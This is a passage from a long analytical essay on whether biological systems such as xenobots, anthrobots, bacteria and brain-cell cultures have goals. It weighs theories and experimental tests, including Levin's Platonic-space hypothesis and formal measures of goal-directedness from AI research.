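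He also thinks that DiFrisco and Gawne ask too much of natural selection. Selection gave foxes the tendency to chase hares, but it doesn't tell us whether this fox will bother today, or which way the hare will turn. Those depend on hunger, terrain, past experience and how the animal weighs them. Ball hopes for a general theory of how organisms set priorities among such things and resolve conflicts between them. He extends the point to a microscopic hunter and the bacterium it pursues, where much simpler links between sensing and movement do the job. (He calls the hunter a "phage", but the description fits a white blood cell better than the virus of that name, which can't propel itself.)

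Ball is right that explaining how something happens doesn't make it less real. But he compares agency with melting, which can be measured. A gram of ice at 0 °C absorbs about 334 joules as it melts without getting any warmer, so anyone with a thermometer and a steady heater can see when melting starts and stops. Researchers have no comparable measurement for agency, and Ball says only that it is "at least conceivable" that they could make the concept measurable. His argument shows that agency might be real in xenobots even if biologists explained their every movement, but it gives no reason to think that it is.

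He would probably not call a thermostat an agent. He regards agency as perhaps the key property that sets living matter apart, and contrasts it with carrying out instructions automatically. But he also says that errors can exist only where there are goals, and a thermostat corrects errors. On his view, it may be goal-directed without being an agent, like the nanobots he discusses, whose goals came from a programmer.

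DiFrisco and Gawne's dispute with Levin is partly about facts. Levin says that thinking in terms of goals has led his laboratory to discoveries, while DiFrisco and Gawne see no evidence that it advances experimental research. This is hard to settle from the laboratory's record, because nobody can rerun the past twenty years with the same laboratory and talent but a different vocabulary. A better test would be to have each side predict the result of the same new experiment.

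### Guidance from outside

McShea looks for the source of goal-directedness around the system instead of inside it. In his theory, a goal-directed entity moves within a larger field that directs it. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, illustrate this with a dung beetle, which has to get its ball of dung away from the pile before another beetle steals it. The beetle keeps to a straight course over stones and through grass. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way, because they had been steering by the pattern of polarised light overhead.

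Babcock and McShea argue that no purely internal mechanism could keep the beetle on course. If the beetle followed a fixed list of steps, the first stone that knocked it aside would make the rest of the list useless. The light, however, can still guide the beetle from wherever it ends up. They say cells in an embryo find their places in a similar way, by following chemical gradients that stretch across many cells. The theory's main strength is that it explains persistence and plasticity together without appealing to intentions.

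Babcock and McShea also accept a conclusion that most philosophers try to avoid, that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally, because gravity directs it to the bottom. The ball in the bowl must then be goal-directed too. But the rock lacks agency, which they define as direction by fields inside the system. A swimmer dragged out to sea by a current is moving away from the shore in a goal-directed way, but not as an agent. If she swims out to get away from noisy children, she is an agent, because her own wants direct her muscles.

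But a field can guide something without determining where it is going. If the air around a thermostat is at 21 °C, the boiler stays off when the dial is at 20 and comes on when the dial is at 22, even though the surrounding field is the same. The beetle raises the same problem. Babcock and McShea write that only the light carries the information about which way leads away from the dung pile, but the sky doesn't show where the pile is. A beetle could use the same sky as a compass to head north or south, so it has to keep track of its own bearing.

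Levin and Resnik make the related objection that fields are helpful but insufficient, since one also needs to know how cells interpret them. Babcock and McShea could reply that the thermostat's setting is part of a larger structure that directs a smaller part, the switch. The thermostat would then be a very slight agent, perhaps a little less of one than the bacterium they use as an example. Babcock and McShea concede that the theory explains goal-directedness once someone has observed it, but doesn't predict which things will show it.

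Describing anthrobots as seeking damaged tissue suggests what to look for. To be drawn to the damage, they would have to follow something that spreads from it through the dish, such as a substance leaking from the torn cells. Gumuskaya and colleagues have not reported anything like this.

### Minds from a non-physical space

One can hold any of these four views and still believe that everything in a xenobot is physical. In *Ingressing Minds* (*Philosophies*, 2026), Levin argues against that belief and proposes that non-physical patterns help shape bodies and machines.

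He calls the place where these patterns exist "Platonic space", after Plato's theory that the things around us reflect perfect, unchanging forms. Levin (2025), in *Symposium on the Platonic Space*, defines it as a "structured, non-physical space of patterns", such as the properties of mathematical objects. "Ingression", a term he shares with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, is the entry of a pattern into the physical world. The 2026 paper puts forward three hypotheses:

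1. The patterns have different degrees of agency. Static mathematical truths are at one end of the range, and minds of various sorts are towards the other.
2. A mind is related to its body in the way that mathematical facts are related to the physical world.
3. Living things have no monopoly on the "free lunches" that the patterns provide. Machines receive them too.

This goes well beyond the experimental framework. In February, Levin and Resnik answered the charge that they had abandoned scientific materialism by saying that they were not assuming any irreducible minds. They also denied that all matter has some degree of intelligence, and gave granite as an example of matter that has none. Five weeks later, Levin wrote in *A short argument on Platonic Space* (2026) that there are "no truly dumb machines and dead matter". The subtitle of *Ingressing Minds* changed from describing patterns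 as "beyond genetics and environment" in an earlier preprint to "non-physical" in the published version.

The short argument starts from mathematical facts, such as how the prime numbers are distributed. Physicists can't discover these facts with the tools of physics, and no change to the constants of nature at the Big Bang would have altered them. People discover them rather than invent them. Levin's example is the number *e*, whose value follows from minimal assumptions. These facts also matter to physics and biology, because evolution can exploit them without having to create them.

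Much of this is respectable. Many mathematicians think of their subject this way, though philosophers still argue about it. Mathematical facts also help explain physical events. Nobody can share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children, because 23 is not divisible by three, not because some force prevents it. Similarly, a thermostat whose sensor responds late will let the room overshoot the set temperature, whether its parts are brass or plastic.

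It is much less clear that such facts are causes. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's idea that A causes B if changing A would have changed B, and says that Platonic patterns qualify. But nobody can change the prime numbers, and Levin's argument starts from the premise that nothing could. Making the thermostat's sensor respond sooner would change the sensor but leave the mathematics as it was.

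The step from mathematical facts to minds has even less support. Levin asks why Platonic space couldn't contain patterns that are intelligent to some degree, but even if it could, that is no reason to think it does.

He does give a reason for looking beyond physics and heredity, which is that biobots are new. In *Discussion 1 with Katrina Schleisman and David Burke*, he says that evolution shaped the human body over millions of years of trial and error, and asks when the equivalent work was done for anthrobots. He finds it "highly unsatisfying" to hear that they are emergent. But as with xenobots, evolution had already produced the parts, in this case airway cells that stick together, form a lining and beat their cilia.

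Levin's hypothesis implies that even a thermostat receives something from Platonic space, if only a little. But the record of temperatures and switchings would look the same if it received nothing. Levin emphasizes that his ideas can drive new research, and they may well do so. The idea that heat is a fluid, which Carnot used, also led to new research, although it was false.

Levin expected resistance to this position, and according to Quanta Magazine, he wrote in September 2026 that it had "by far generated the most pushback" of all his unpopular ones. He apologised to collaborators and colleagues for any "shrapnel". Some of the warmest interest has come from outside biology. In *Dialogue with Michael Levin*, footnotes2plato translates the theory into Whitehead's terms, but cautions that for Whitehead the forms never change and nobody invents new ones; only their relevance changes as the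 world develops. In *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?*, an admiring profile for LIFE, McCormick recalls a friend describing Levin as the most important scientist alive.

Advocates of intelligent design, who believe that a designer planned living things, were interested in Levin's ideas before the paper appeared. Science and Culture Today's *Burgess's Ultimate Engineering Challenges Maverick Michael Levin* (2026) answered an earlier statement of the theory by arguing that Platonic patterns can't explain why bodies are so well designed unless a mind chose among those patterns. The argument assumes that living things are optimally designed, which Levin's hypothesis doesn't require and most biologists would reject. *The Levin Teleology Revolution Is Here* (2026), from the same outlet, welcomed his work with Resnik but acknowledged that Levin carefully separates his ideas from intelligent design.

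In *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, Levin says that his laboratory's findings of goal-directedness in development don't by themselves motivate the Platonic theory, and that a simpler, more traditional account of them is perfectly possible. A biologist can therefore use TAME and ignore *Ingressing Minds*. By the same reasoning, an experiment proving that xenobots pursue goals would not be evidence for a non-physical space.

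## Which experiments can tell a goal from a reaction?

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards food, although it has no nerves and can't steer. Biologists understand this behaviour, called chemotaxis, in more detail than almost any other, so it is a good case for trying out proposed tests for goals. The bacterium passes some of these tests and fails others.

*E. coli* alternates between runs, which are fairly straight swims of about a second, and tumbles, which leave it pointing in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the current concentration of an attractive chemical with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, it tends to swim for longer before tumbling.

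Suppose a bacterium swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.2 seconds up the food gradient and 1 second down it. If it makes equal numbers of each, it moves 24 micrometres towards the food for every 20 it moves away. Ignoring the time spent tumbling, that is a net 4 micrometres every 2.2 seconds, or about 1.8 micrometres per second.

### Obstacles, starting points and null models

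James's test is to block the usual route. A bacterium that runs into a grain of sand will usually get past it, because its next tumble points it in a different direction. A deep pocket would hold the bacterium much longer if food were diffusing in through the closed end, because it would cut short its runs towards the exit. So the result depends on the obstacle as well as the system. Random movement also gets round obstacles eventually, as when gas leaks out of a box, so a detour is better evidence of a goal if it is quicker than random movement would be.

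Changing the starting point is a weaker test. Bacteria released at different places in a gradient all drift the same way, which rules out a fixed sequence of movements. But the ball in the bowl also reaches the bottom wherever it is released.

A null model for chemotaxis is a simulated bacterium that runs and tumbles at the usual rate but ignores the concentration of food. It spreads out in all directions, whereas real bacteria drift towards the food, so the real ones must be responding to the chemical. However, showing that real behaviour differs from a null model rules out only that model. If the modeller adds a fixed rule to tumble less when the concentration is rising, the simulated bacterium drifts towards the food too, and following such a rule is still reactive dynamics.

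### Changing what the outcome is worth

Animal psychologists use a stricter test called outcome devaluation. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, they made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered anything, so they couldn't learn by pressing it that it led to food they now disliked. The rats that had been made ill still pressed less than the others, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the pellets.

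Adams also found that rats with much more training kept pressing the lever even after he devalued the pellets. Psychologists call this a habit, although the movement looks the same as pressing to get food.

*E. coli* does badly on the nearest equivalent of this test. In 1969, Julius Adler reported that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swam towards it. The comparison isn't exact, because the mutants had had no chance to learn that galactose was useless to them. *E. coli* also has receptors that respond to its energy supply, so some of its swimming depends on what it can use, but for the chemicals Adler studied, detecting the molecule was enough to attract the bacteria.

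A devaluation test requires an outcome that matters to the system and whose value an experimenter can change separately from the action. This is hard to arrange for a xenobot, which doesn't eat, and it makes no sense for a list of numbers. Failing the test doesn't rule out a goal in the minimal sense, since a rat that presses a lever out of strong habit fails it but may still find its way to the lever from anywhere in the cage.

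### Behaviour that counts as a mistake

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that can go right or wrong. An animal can eat the wrong berry, for example, but a stone can't roll down a hill mistakenly. Their main example is blood clotting, where a clot is a mistake if it forms in an intact artery or forms too late to stop bleeding.

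One explanation for such mistakes is that a system responds to a marker, a cue that normally accompanies a condition, and not to the condition itself. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, can't detect an injury directly. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that blood normally meets only when a vessel is damaged. Something else with the same sequence could set off clotting without an injury.

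*E. coli* does well on this test because it swims towards some molecules that resemble food but that it can't use, which looks like a mistake. The same kind of observation counts against the bacterium in a devaluation test, because that is a test of whether behaviour depends on what the outcome is currently worth, not of whether there is a standard by which the behaviour can fail.

It is hard to say where the standard for a mistake comes from. Hill and colleagues base theirs on effective action, and their main cases concern survival. This works well for bacteria and blood, but less well for an anthrobot swimming in circles. Whether the circling is a mistake depends on what the anthrobot was trying to do, which is what's in dispute.

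Researchers could partly avoid this circularity by naming the marker in advance. If it is a substance from torn cells, for example, they could put that substance on an intact sheet. Anthrobots that gathered there would be responding to the marker even though there was no damage.

### Finding the setting

The most informative test is to find the internal variable that is supposed to encode the goal, change it, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. This test fits the definition in *Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022), which defines goals as physical states that a system can monitor, depends on to keep functioning, and tends to return to after a disturbance.

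*E. coli* does have such a variable, though it isn't the one an observer would expect. Let *a* be the activity of its receptors, which makes tumbling more likely. An attractant lowers *a* almost at once. Small chemical tags called methyl groups raise it again. In the standard model, one enzyme adds tags at a steady rate *R*, and another removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *Ba*. The number of tags, *m*, then changes as

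d*m*/d*t* = *R* − *Ba*

The number of tags stops changing only when *a* = *R*/*B*, whatever the concentration of food. When the bacterium enters a richer area, it tumbles less for a while and then returns to its usual rate. In the meantime, the tags are a record of the recent past.

Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999 by varying how much of the first enzyme the cells made. Cells with more of it tumbled more often, but after a change in concentration they still returned to their previous rate.

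*E. coli* therefore has a setting, as a thermostat does, but for the activity of its own receptors. The model contains no variable for a place or an amount of food. The bacterium moves towards food because its receptors take time to return to their setting. An observer who watched only the swimming would have named the wrong goal, or at least a different one. The test can also miss a setting that is spread across many parts of the cell, so failing to find one doesn't prove there is none.

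### Nerve cells that play Pong

The remaining test is whether a system learns. The best-known claim that cells in a dish can learn comes from *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022). The team grew a single layer of mouse or human brain cells on a chip whose electrodes could stimulate the cells and record from them, and connected it to a simulation of Pong, the arcade game in which a paddle returns a ball. Scientific American explained that the cells responded to electrical signals, and researchers later turned the signals and responses into pictures of a game.

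The game worked as follows:

1. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, through which electrodes were active and how fast they pulsed.
2. Activity in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.
3. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second.
4. After a miss, the cells received unpredictable pulses for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

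The cells got no reward in the usual sense. Kagan and colleagues expected, based on Friston's free energy principle, that the cells would change their activity to avoid unpredictable input.

They compared the average rally in the first five minutes of a session with the average over the next fifteen.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Cultures, chips or random seeds | Significant improvement? |
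|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cells | 101 | 9 | Yes (*t* = 6.15) |
| Human cells | 138 | 11 | Yes (*t* = 10.44) |
| Cells given no information about the ball | 42 | 20 | No |
| Chips with liquid but no cells | 80 | 6 | No |
| Random noise in software | 38 | 3 | No |

The average improvement was about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells, which is a moderate to large effect. The standard deviation here measures how much the improvement varied between sessions, and each effect size is *t* divided by the square root of the number of sessions.

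The *p* values are less secure. The reported value for human cells, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, is what a paired test gives if all 138 sessions are independent, but the sessions used only 11 cultures. In the worst case, every session with the same culture would give the same result, so there would be only 11 independent data points. Then *t* would be about 2.9 and *p* about 0.015. For mouse cells, the worst case is a *t* of 1.8 and a *p* of about 0.10. The correct values are probably somewhere between these extremes, so the human result looks fairly solid and the mouse result less so.

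The human cultures also started badly, doing worse than the noise and the chips without cells in the first five minutes, so part of their improvement was catching up. They finished with longer average rallies than every control group, but significantly beat only the noise on the number of rallies with more than three hits. More movement doesn't explain the improvement, because the noise moved the paddle most and didn't get better.

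### What the feedback did

In a second experiment, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback. 27 cultures received the usual bursts, 17 received silence instead, and 15 received no feedback. For those 15, the ball bounced on after a miss, but the cells still received its position. Only the cultures that received bursts improved significantly during a session (*t* = 7.48), with an effect size of about 0.5 if all 27 completed their nine sessions. In the last fifteen minutes, they also did better than both other groups, and the silence group did better than the no-feedback group.

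This is good evidence that feedback matters, but it doesn't show why, because the groups also received different stimulation. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing stimulation that is decoupled from the game. Psychologists call one version a yoked control. A researcher would record every pulse that one culture receives while playing and deliver the same pulses to a second culture whose activity doesn't move the paddle. If the second culture then played as well as the first when given control, the pulses alone would explain the improvement.

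Even if the yoked cultures didn't improve, there would still be a simple explanation that doesn't require the cells to predict anything. Suppose half of a culture's possible firing patterns return three balls in four, and the other half return one in four. A hit leaves the pattern alone, while the unpredictable pulses after a miss replace it with another at random. A good pattern then lasts four balls on average, and a bad one lasts one and a third. In the long run the culture spends three quarters of its time in good patterns, so its hit rate rises from 50% to 62.5%.

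The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby built a machine on this principle in the 1940s. Kagan and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which unpredictable stimulation may destabilise the connections that led to a miss.

A system like this would have a goal in the minimal sense. If someone swapped the region that moves the paddle up with the one that moves it down, the system would start missing the ball, reshuffle its patterns and recover. But the experimenters chose the goal when they decided which event would trigger the reshuffling, and the paper's term for this is "externally defined goal-directed behavior".

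Swapping the feedback so that unpredictable pulses follow hits wouldn't distinguish shuffling from a preference for predictable input, because the culture should learn to miss in either case. A devaluation test might distinguish them. Outside the game, researchers could repeatedly deliver the burst that signals a hit, each time followed by unpredictable pulses, and then let the culture play without feedback. If it had been playing to get that burst, it should now hit the ball less often. Nobody seems to have tried this.

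### The argument over "sentience"

Thirty researchers (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) replied in the same journal with *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. They challenged the central claim that a layer of brain cells can "display intelligent and sentient behavior", and defended the widespread negative reaction among scientists as legitimate.

The original paper defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. By that definition, *E. coli* is sentient too. Most readers would take "sentience" to mean that the cells could feel something, which the experiment wasn't designed to test.

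In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) denied trying to oversell their work. They wrote that they had meant "sentience" to be deflationary, like "surprise" in Friston's theory, which refers to how improbable an input is. They proposed that future papers include glossaries and acknowledged that their introduction had omitted earlier work that the critics identified. They also cited an analysis in which less than 9% of the response to their work was negative, but this isn't evidence that their claims are true.

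A glossary would have prevented much of this argument, but the experiment would still have lacked the yoked control, and the reply contains no new data. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones put it well when the paper came out, telling the Science Media Centre that these were "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

### Later players

Other systems have since learned, or appeared to learn, similar games. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi connected a lifeless gel to a simulated game of Pong. Stimulation moves ions through the gel, and they take time to drift back, so their distribution retains a trace of earlier stimulation. According to Popular Science's *A lifeless hydrogel blob can play Pong*, the gel's accuracy improved by at most about 10% and peaked after 20 minutes.

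So getting better at Pong doesn't require nerve cells, or anything most people would call learning. But the gel is only a partial null model for the brain cells, because a full one would also have to improve with the usual feedback and fail to improve without it.

The most ambitious successor used brain organoids, small lumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave them the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The researchers' software "coached" the tissue with electrical signals (UC Santa Cruz, 2026). According to the University of California's invention summary, *Organoid Training System and Methods*, training signals chosen by a reinforcement-learning program worked better for most organoids than random signals or none. Proficiency exceeded 45% in trials with continuous adaptive training.

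The comparison with random signals fills part of the gap in the Pong study by showing that stimulation alone wasn't enough. But the program chose signals by how well they worked, so the goal of keeping the pole up was in the software. The program could have been shaping the tissue as a potter shapes clay. To find out whether the organoids had acquired the goal, researchers would have to turn off the coaching, alter the cart, and see whether the organoids adjusted. Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* reports that they didn't retain the skill for long. The Pong cultures also seemed to start over at each session.

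*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares the Pong cultures with deep reinforcement learning, a method for training AI systems. How fast the cultures learn is a separate question from whether the goal is their own.

### Learning or a lasting after-effect?

All learning leaves a physical trace, so finding an ordinary physical mechanism, such as drifting ions, doesn't show that a system hasn't learned. But a bent wire also keeps a trace of its past without having learned anything. Learning differs from other lasting changes in what the change depends on.

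If the change is learning about a relationship between events, it should occur when the events go together and not when the same events happen separately. It should also be specific, because a system that responds more to everything may just have become more excitable. When the relationship changes, the response should change too. In a game, the system's own actions also have to make a difference, which is why the yoked control is so important.

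*E. coli*'s methyl groups act as a memory lasting seconds, but they record only how much of a chemical was around. Nobody seems to have shown that a bacterium exposed to sugar and a neutral chemical together will later swim towards the neutral chemical alone.

Levin and his co-workers have looked for this kind of association in simulated gene-regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. The Levin Lab's *Preprints* lists a 2024 study of conditioning in such networks by Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin, and a 2025 study of how to reset their memories. The procedure resembles Pavlov's with dogs. The researchers pick one stimulus that activates a response gene and another that doesn't, apply both together, and then check whether the second now activates the gene on its own. Stimulation moves the network into a different stable state without changing its equations.

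A hypothetical network with two genes can do this. Let *U* be the effective stimulus and *N* the neutral one. A gene *M* switches on if *U* and *N* arrive together, and then keeps itself on. The response gene is active if *U* is present, or if *N* is present while *M* is on.

| Stimulus, in order | *M* afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *N* alone | Off | No |
| *U* alone | Off | Yes |
| *U* and *N* together | On | Yes |
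| *N* alone | On | Yes |

The network passes the test for association, because giving *U* and *N* separately would never have switched *M* on. It fails the test of changing the relationship, because *M* stays on even if *U* never follows *N* again. The network shows that learning can occur without a goal, since it has learned something but has no goal for that learning to serve. A thermostat is the opposite case, as it can have a goal without learning.

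Researchers are also trying to train living cells outside the nervous system. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells* (2024), Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues gave human cells, including a line derived from kidney, either several short, spaced chemical pulses or one long pulse. The spaced pulses switched on a gene controlled by memory-related signals more strongly and for longer, much as spaced revision works better than cramming. This shows that the cells were sensitive to the timing of the stimulus as well as its amount. However, they did not learn to associate two events, and they had nothing to gain from responding.

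Three 2026 preprints listed by the Levin Lab extend this work. Erickson and colleagues describe a platform for automatically training the physiology of mammalian cells. Pai and colleagues study memory in a "synthetic living construct", which is probably a xenobot, given their earlier work. Sediqi and colleagues report that past exposure to ions shapes later responses in the cell nucleus, which is an effect of history but needn't be learning. An automated platform could make the missing controls much easier to run, because it can deliver paired, unpaired and yoked stimuli to large numbers of cells. Even a clear success would show only that cells can learn, and it would still take a devaluation test to show that they act for the sake of what they have learned about.

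### Which tests have researchers run?

Researchers have tested sorting lists, xenobots and anthrobots very unevenly, and some of the most informative tests are missing for all three.

| Test | Sorting lists | Xenobots | Anthrobots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | Run with frozen cells. Only selection cells can jump past an immovable one | Not run | Not run |
| Disturb the system or change its starting point | Shuffled lists all reached perfect order; nobody disturbed the clusters | Cuts healed, but C-shapes didn't become balls again. Upside-down muscle-driven bodies travelled much less | 16 of 23 regained their shape after a needle wound. No test of whether they return to damaged tissue |
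| Compare with a null model | Clustering peaked only 0.04 to 0.12 above controls with identical rules. None run for delayed gratification | Simulated bodies without sensing also made piles | None run for movement. Agarose alone didn't close the gap in nerve tissue |
| Devalue the outcome | Not run, and nothing has value to a list | Not run | Not run |
| Look for learning | Not run; the rules are fixed | A 2026 preprint on memory probably concerns xenobots | Described as under way in 2025 |
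| Look for mistakes | Not run; "errors" are relative to the programmers' aim | Not run | Not run |
| Find and alter the setting | Selection cells store a target position, which nobody altered. No rule refers to clustering | No setting found | No setting found |

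## Can goal-directedness be measured mathematically?

Most tests for goals give a yes-or-no answer, and sensible tests can disagree, as they do about *E. coli*. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness as a number instead. Most of them work on artificial intelligence, where it is easy to record everything a system does and rerun it under altered conditions. Their measures agree on clear cases but differ on thermostats, reflexes and sorting programs. Because the measures are formulas, one can usually see which assumption causes a disagreement.

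### A goal or a list of responses?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records what a system senses and does at each step, then compares two kinds of description. A device description lists the system's responses to its inputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action towards it. The observer starts with no preference between the two, and Bayes' rule gives

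*P*(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to the actions that occurred, and *D* is the same for the device descriptions.

In one version, a description that takes *n* bits to write down starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter descriptions count for more. A thermostat's rule and goal predict the same switching, so only the lengths of the two descriptions matter. If the goal description is three bits longer, the odds are 8 to 1 against the thermostat being an agent, but they might favour it being one in a language that can state the goal very briefly.

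The team tried the method on a simulated triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could respond only to the square in front of it and its own last move. Described as an agent, it could only be trying to reach one of the balloons. The table gives each description's surprise, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's path. A lower surprise means the description predicted the path better.

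| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy path favours an agent even more strongly, because that balloon was hard to reach and the long route gave more evidence.

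The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device. But giving each of the four directions an equal chance would have produced a surprise of 138.6, lower than under either description, so the 92% means only that the device descriptions fit the path less badly than the alternative.

The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device descriptions had a surprise of 64.5, while the agent descriptions had 92.1 if the goal had to stay the same and 30.3 if it could change. Whether the triangle counted as an agent therefore depended on whether the observer let its goal change. The wall-following triangle was unlikely to count as an agent, because no goal on the list involved walls.

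Nobody seems to have applied this method to biobots, although the only data it needs are recorded paths. It would probably classify an anthrobot that circled for five hours as a device, as it did the circling triangle. Researchers would have to list the candidate goals beforehand, which would be useful in itself.

### What if the actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that this approach considers only what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It does the best possible job of stopping the water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects.

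They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse ends up in the square it heads for 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips the opposite way 75% of the time. The two chances trade places, and a mouse that has learned about the new ice should head left. If it does, it had been heading right because of where that led. A mouse with a fixed habit would go on heading right and find the cheese 30% of the time.

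A further experiment separates ends from means by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese should then stop adjusting to the ice, whereas one that likes the right-hand square for its own sake should continue. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are objectives. They prove it correct only under strong assumptions, including that the agent learns of every change and responds optimally.

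A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, together, as an agent.

Muscle-driven xenobots give a similar result. When Kriegman and colleagues added water resistance to their simulation, the search program produced different bodies. The finished tissue did not adjust in this way when the researchers turned it upside down. By this definition, the agent was the search together with the tissue it produced, not the tissue alone. Bubble cells don't adjust either. If every swap also knocked a third number out of place, the cells would keep following the same rule, while the programmers would rewrite it.

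However, including the process of creation allows many things to pass the test. For example, natural selection would have given a moth wings of a different colour if their colour had affected predators differently. The moth's colour, together with its evolution, therefore passes, although most people would not call a moth's colour an action.

### Goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree instead of a yes or a no. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It works as follows:

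1. The observer chooses which of the system's actions to treat as decisions, and gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how well it serves the supposed goal.
2. For every average utility that the system could achieve, the observer works out the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does.
3. From these behaviours, the observer picks the one that best predicts what the system really does.
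4. The score is how much better this prediction is than assuming that every action is equally likely.

As a formula,

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *q*(action | situation) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

where *q* is one of the behaviours from step 2 and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum runs over the system's decisions, E is the average over what the system really does, and the maximum is over all the behaviours from step 2. For a single decision, *q* is proportional to exp(*β* × utility). A *β* of zero means choosing at random, and a larger *β* means choosing the better action more reliably.

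Take a system that picks the better of two actions 90% of the time. Let the better action have a utility of 1 and the worse one −1. The best model also picks the better action 90% of the time, which requires *β* = ln 3, or about 1.10. The score in bits is

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.137 − 0.332 + 1 = 0.531

so the system is about 0.53 bits above chance. MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of 80% and get 0.19 in natural logarithms, which is 0.28 bits. Other levels of reliability give these scores:

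| How often the system picks the better action | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

In the last row, a system that reliably picks the worse action scores as high as one that reliably picks the better action, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the first system's score for anyone who prefers to treat the two differently.

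The score is best understood as evidence against pure chance. Ten independent decisions at 90% give 5.3 bits, or typical odds of about 40 to 1. A longer recording gives a higher total, so a fair comparison between two systems would divide each system's score by its number of decisions. The score doesn't change if the observer doubles every utility, and it is zero for any outcome the system can't affect.

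The researchers tested MEG on a simulated agent that crosses a windy grid beside a cliff. With a single goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 in natural units. When they enlarged the goal to three squares, the score fell to 16.8 because it was easier to succeed by accident. But when a program searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed at about 32 to 35 however large the real goal was. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the real one did. An observer relying on the score would have attributed to the agent a goal that nobody had given it.

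How a system makes mistakes also affects its score. An agent that acted at random one time in ten scored only 2.4 for the real goal. This is probably because, in the model, an agent that wants to avoid a cliff is more careful near the edge, whereas random mistakes happen anywhere.

### Why a reflex can score as high as a planner

Imagine two mice that can smell whether cheese is to the left or the right. One considers where each move would lead and chooses accordingly. The other has a nerve that turns it towards the stronger smell. Both reach the cheese every time, so both score 1 bit on MEG, the maximum for a choice between two actions. MEG depends only on how often each action follows each situation, which is the same for both mice. A system that only reacts to its surroundings can therefore get a high score.

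Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. One part of it converts each position directly into a move and can play at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this part would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win" is very short. Their measure would therefore tend to classify a simple reflex as a device and a complicated one as an agent, although neither plans anything.

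The mice behave differently if someone changes what their movements do. On ice that always carries them the opposite way, the planner can learn to walk away from the cheese, while the other mouse keeps turning towards it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the conditions in which it was calculated, and suggest that looking at behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. A single change might not be enough, though, because a mouse with a second reflex for slippery ground would also pass the ice test.

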